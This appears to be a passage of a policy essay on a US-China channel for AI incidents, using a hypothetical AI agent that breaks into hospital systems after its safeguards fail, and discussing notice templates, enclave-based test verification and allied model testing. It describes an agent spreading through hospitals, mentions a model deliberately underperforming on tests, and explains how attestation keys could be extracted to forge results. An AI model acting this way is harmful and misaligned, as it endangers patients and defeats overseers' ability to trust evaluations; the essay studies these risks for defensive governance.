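| The addresses of the servers the agent used | Block them and search other hospitals' logs | A little about how the company runs its tests |
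| When and how the company stopped the agent | Judge whether the danger has passed | How well the company can monitor its agents |
| The flaw the agent exploited | Repair it | A way into any hospital that still has the flaw, including American ones |
| A full record of the agent's steps | Check whether a person directed it | How the model carries out an attack and how its safeguards failed |

Washington could send the first two items within hours, along with a bare statement that the company had stopped the agent, without revealing much about the model. The first two items would be enough for the hospital to start protecting itself. The full record would be the strongest evidence that nobody had ordered the intrusion, but it is what Washington would least want to share. Beijing could therefore get enough information to limit the damage and still not be sure that the intrusion was an accident.

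The two governments would also need to agree on how to respond to a notice. Beijing could promptly confirm that it had received the message, ask questions and hold off on retaliation while both sides investigated. But it might also publish the notice and present it as an American confession, which would make Washington slower to send the next one. A promise to keep notices confidential at first would reduce that risk, as it did for the American and Soviet navies.

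### Who fears what?

Some Americans who have dealt with China fear that Beijing would use AI talks to win concessions. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration should base its expectations on American interests. The newspaper describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and secures better terms, and Washington later decides that the deal hurt American companies. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations under President Obama as examples.

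Singer supports talks but thinks the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises. He has a strong case, because Washington could not easily take the chips back if Beijing later dropped its promises. But his argument does not apply to a warning about a hospital, which would not require the United States to sell China anything.

In July 2026, former American officials gave a different reason for talking, saying that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official could take that as a reason to say as little as possible, much as Iraq had reason to fear what inspectors would learn.

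Many Chinese scholars judge the American offer by what Washington does about chips. Fudan University calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. Its analysis criticises American rules from January 2026 under which certain chips for China must first go through the United States for testing, where China fears someone could tamper with them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a more limited request in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), asking governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The Commerce Department's rules of 16 November did the opposite. No public evidence shows whether the timing was deliberate, but Beijing had an obvious reason to resent it.

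Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, says that Washington appears to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological lead. Bessent more or less confirms this, saying that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". Export controls show that the United States wants to stay ahead, but they are weak evidence that it would lie about an accident in a hospital. They could still damage the channel, because China has previously refused calls in protest at American behaviour.

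Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the two governments instead held their AI talks as part of trade negotiations. The advantage was that the officials already met regularly and had their presidents' backing. But it also means a quarrel over chips or tariffs could lead either government to cancel a meeting about AI accidents.

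Xiao also criticizes Beijing. She wrote in early September that China had not published a clear agenda for the dialogue and had left the United States to shape much of it. She proposes starting with emergency contact points between government agencies, and suggests that the two countries also identify protected categories of critical infrastructure. If both promised not to attack hospitals, Beijing would have a little more reason to believe that an intrusion was accidental, although such a promise is easy to make.

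American supporters of a narrow channel make similar arguments. Singer thinks talks are more promising than in 2024 because both countries now take extreme risks seriously. As evidence, he cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for such risks, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his own company's. EconoTimes reports that Chan would start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

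The hospital example supports the case for a narrow channel, because the information the hospital needs first is also the least sensitive. An accidental AI attack could harm patients long before the two governments settled their dispute over chips. But a narrow channel would do little to ease suspicion that someone had ordered the attack. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when relations were tense, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

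## Can useful information be shared without giving away an advantage?

In the hospital example, the full record of the agent's steps would be the best evidence that nobody ordered the intrusion, but Washington would have good reason not to send it. American and Russian inspectors solved a similar problem by counting warheads under covers that hid their design. Researchers have looked for similar methods for AI. A government could share only knowledge that makes AI safer, send only a few facts, or prove a claim without showing the data behind it. It could also start with allies, who have less to fear from each other.

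### Locks for the enemy's bombs

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop a weapon from working until someone enters a code. A lock makes an unauthorised launch less likely without making the bomb more powerful, so Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union, citing *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety assistance between rivals. Some of the sharing was public, as in December 1962, when the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, discussed the locks in a Michigan speech partly meant for a Soviet audience.

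Ding attributes the success largely to the simplicity of the early locks, which Americans could explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Later locks were built deep into the warhead, so explaining how to install one would have revealed part of the bomb's design. Complicated safety systems also depend on know-how that engineers pass on by working together, which is difficult if their governments don't trust each other. China sought American help with locks in the 1990s, and American officials considered offering them to Pakistan after 2001, but the United States did not provide them in either case. Pakistan also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch. But it accepted American training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites, which revealed little to either side about the other's warheads.

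The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American hints contributed. The case is therefore better evidence that a rival can safely give such help than that the help has an effect.

### What AI safety researchers could share

Few AI safety measures are as separate from the technology they make safer as early locks were from nuclear weapons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used technique, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers but also more useful, so a country that taught the technique to a rival would improve the rival's products.

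Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They apply these to four areas of research:

| Area | Main dangers | How rivals could limit them |
|---|---|---|
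| Methods for verifying claims about AI | Revealing how chips or data centres work; a back door that lets one side fake compliance | Develop the methods in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws |
| Shared procedures, such as a common definition of an incident | States bending the standard to suit their own interests | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers or testing software | Misuse of the computers; tampering with the software | Share general testing software |
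| Methods for testing models | Teaching the rival how to get more out of its models | Test for false or biased answers instead of hacking skills |

Some researchers judge verification methods and shared procedures to be easier to share without giving away an advantage. Testing methods are harder to share because evaluators must get a model's best performance out of it to learn how much harm it could do. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include this instruction in their products. A government that shared a new technique like this to improve safety tests would also improve its rival's models.

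Bucknall and colleagues reached this ranking by argument rather than by studying joint projects, and did not compare the benefits of the four areas. Shared procedures are safe mainly because they contain little new information. A common definition of an incident would have helped officials in Washington decide whether to report the hospital intrusion, but it would not have helped the hospital work out which machines to disconnect.

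American and Chinese researchers already cooperate without waiting for their governments. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and the joint papers show only that researchers will cooperate on work they are willing to publish.

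In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose roughly the same approach for the official dialogue. They recommend a modest exchange of good technical practice on shared dangers such as cyber attacks and unreliable models, without giving China access to American models. This would be easy and fairly safe, but it would be of little use to a government that needs to know what a particular agent has just done.

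### A form for bad news

To share useful information without giving away an advantage, a government needs a message specific enough to act on and short enough to be safe to send. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. It proposed a light notification system that the American and Chinese governments could use to send each other technical facts about an incident, though neither would have to. Officials would not use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy.

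Existing lines are poorly suited to this. A call on the telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, and the people who answer may know little about AI. Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian hands, because political disputes often disrupt military contacts first. In the US, the State Department could run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Both sides would also exchange routine messages to keep staff in practice.

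After the two countries agreed on a channel in September, an IAPS memo recommended that they use a standard template for their messages. Fixed fields protect the sender because officials can decide what to reveal beforehand, while they are calm and have time to consult the intelligence services and the companies. In an emergency, someone only has to fill in the form. The template also helps the recipient, who knows what each field means and can compare notices.

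Even a short form gives something away. If it has a field for whether the company has stopped the agent and the sender leaves it blank, the recipient will suspect the answer is no. A series of notices would also show which kinds of accident a country has most often, and perhaps how quickly its companies detect them. The negotiators could reduce the first problem by including only questions that a sender would answer even when the answer was embarrassing.

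The hospital example shows two gaps in the proposal. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as one that endangers life or property in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response". One hospital that cannot read its test results might not qualify, though a hundred would. Elmgren and Koh would also use other channels for incidents that are clearly the work of a hostile state. This is sensible when the culprit is known, but in the hospital example nobody in Beijing knows yet, and officials who suspected an attack might ignore the channel when using it could correct their mistake. It would be safer for the channel to cover any unexplained intrusion until someone establishes that it does not qualify.

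The rest of the information could follow later. Washington could describe the flaw that the agent exploited once hospitals had installed a patch, and share parts of the agent's record once the company had repaired the safeguards that failed. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings that would include a review after each incident, and Washington could share the information there. But delay helps only if the danger fades, and a jailbreak may keep working on models that people have already downloaded.

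Governments can also restrict who sees the information. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests that some tests of models could stay classified while scientists standardise others for open international use. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution that combines skill in testing models with authority over national security and diplomacy. An emergency notice sent only to testers or only to diplomats might therefore not reach both the people who understand it and those who could call off a retaliation. The sender also cannot stop the recipient from passing the notice to its spies, so it should include only what it is willing to let them read.

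The nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow are the best evidence that standard notices work between rivals, but many of their notices concern planned events. An AI notice would usually report an accident the sender had only just discovered.

### Passing a test in a sealed room

The recipient of a notice has to take the sender's word. Verification methods are meant to make that unnecessary, at least for simple claims, such as that a model scored below an agreed threshold on a test of hacking ability. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the foreign evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train the model to pass.

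They could give both to a trusted third party, which would run the test and announce only the result. This is simple, but each side has to believe that the third party is neutral and can keep out the other side's spies, and Iraq had no reason to believe that of the UN's inspectors.

A chip can take over part of the third party's job. Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read. A test could work like this:

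1. The developer and the evaluator write a testing program together and check that it will release nothing except "pass" or "fail".
2. The developer loads the program into the enclave. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put there.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash, which show that a genuine chip is running the agreed program. Only then does the developer send the encrypted weights and the evaluator the encrypted questions, along with the keys to unlock them inside the enclave.
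4. The program runs the test. The chip signs the result together with a hash of the weights, and then erases the weights and the questions.
5. If the evaluator later wants to know whether the developer is using the model that passed, a second enclave can compute the hash of the model in use. If the two hashes match, it is the same model.

The evaluator learns one fact about the model, and the developer learns nothing about the questions. But if the score is a whole number from 1 to 100 and the evaluator may choose a new threshold for each test, seven tests are enough to find the exact score, because each answer halves the range of possibilities. The two sides would therefore have to fix the threshold and limit the number of tests in advance. The method still can't rule out that the model deliberately did badly or that the developer has a more dangerous model elsewhere. Even a tiny update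 also changes the hash, so each new version needs another test.

Parts of this already work. Nvidia has offered AI chips with protected computing for several years. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* (2025) that ran standard tests on one of Meta's openly available Llama models inside an enclave. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early demonstrations that keep the test data private.

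The weak point is that the developer usually owns the computer. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys, a government that wanted to cheat could forge the signed statements in steps 2 and 4 and get around the protection on Nvidia's chips. The two sides could put the computer in a neutral country with guards from both, but then they would again depend partly on people.

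The manufacturer's key is another obstacle, because the leading chips with this feature come from American companies and China would have to trust them not to help Washington. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any, but even a false accusation of this kind is enough to discredit a test result.

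Cryptography could in theory remove the need to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show others that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data it used. But producing these proofs is slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the size of the model, one step for a model with a trillion weights would take the same equipment almost three years, and training takes many thousands of steps. Proving that a finished model gave a particular answer takes much less computation, so cryptographers will probably be able to verify test results long before they can verify the training of a frontier model.

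In 2026, enclaves are ready for trials between a company and an evaluator who does not expect the company to take the hardware apart, but not for settling a dispute between the United States and China. *The Closing Window* points out that chip monitoring can fail merely because states think the other side may have found a way round it. States could then demand to see everything the chips were doing, or switch their own chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they had no power. Inspectors can check this without cryptography, but the owner loses all the income from the chips while they are off.

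### Starting with friends

Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans, beginning with allies or a single country, partly because governments that trust each other more can accept weaker proof. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, hospitals and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

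Suppose one emergency in the library is an AI agent that spreads through hospitals from rented computers. Under its plan, the AI company will ask the cloud provider to cut the agent off within ten minutes. The provider's plan requires a review by its lawyers, which takes a day, before it disconnects any customer. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but without the registry the two companies would discover the conflict while the agent was still running.

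The registry would not need model weights, test questions or working attacks, but an attacker could learn from the plans where the response would be slow. Mengesha would therefore give wide access to the library of emergencies but restrict access to the plans. He also admits that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and that everyone else might feel safer than they were. Regular exercises would expose some of these plans. The registry is still only a proposal, so the evidence for starting with allies has to come from elsewhere.

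Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their AI safety institutes would test models together. Late that year the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and jointly reported that it solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. They also tested an OpenAI agent in 2025. The American institute, by then renamed CAISI, found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Friendly governments and a company can evidently share even working attacks when one of them can fix the flaws.

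The wider network has handled less sensitive material. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. For its first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone could download, on subjects such as general knowledge and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, which allies had to know before they could compare scores. The trial did not require anyone to reveal a secret. The British institute has found that access to closed models still depends on the companies and the American government.

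China has never belonged to the network, although a Chinese model could cause the next accident. Beijing could also see a group of American allies that sets the rules for AI as another form of containment, alongside the limits on chips. In the essay collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian warns that treating all of AI governance as a matter of "technological containment" leaves less room to cooperate on shared dangers. She wants the United States and China to discuss safety testing. Meanwhile, competing forums are multiplying. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which the G7 invited the heads of AI companies to meet its leaders, the United Nations brought together all 193 members, and China prepared its own world conference.

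Mengesha replies that outsiders can join later if the procedures are compatible. The first trial, for example, used Inspect, testing software that the British institute publishes for free. A laboratory in Shanghai can run the same tests without joining anything or disclosing its scores, and if Beijing later wanted to compare results, its scientists would already know the method. Bucknall and colleagues think that sharing general testing software like this probably reveals no sensitive information.

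The record of an older club, the Missile Technology Control Regime, supports this only in part. The G7 countries set it up in 1987 to limit exports of missiles and their parts. Russia joined in 1995. China promised in the early 1990s to follow the original guidelines from outside, and later issued export rules that resembled the regime's. But when it applied for membership in 2004, the members did not admit it, mainly because they doubted that it enforced those rules. Compatible rules influenced China's behaviour while it was outside the regime, but they did not produce the trust it needed to join.

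An alliance that wants to let China join its AI procedures later would have to plan for that from the start. If the allies send incident notices over their classified networks, or mix technical facts with intelligence about who was responsible, they will have to build a second system for China. They could avoid this by using a plain form in English and Chinese that any government can send over an ordinary secure connection.
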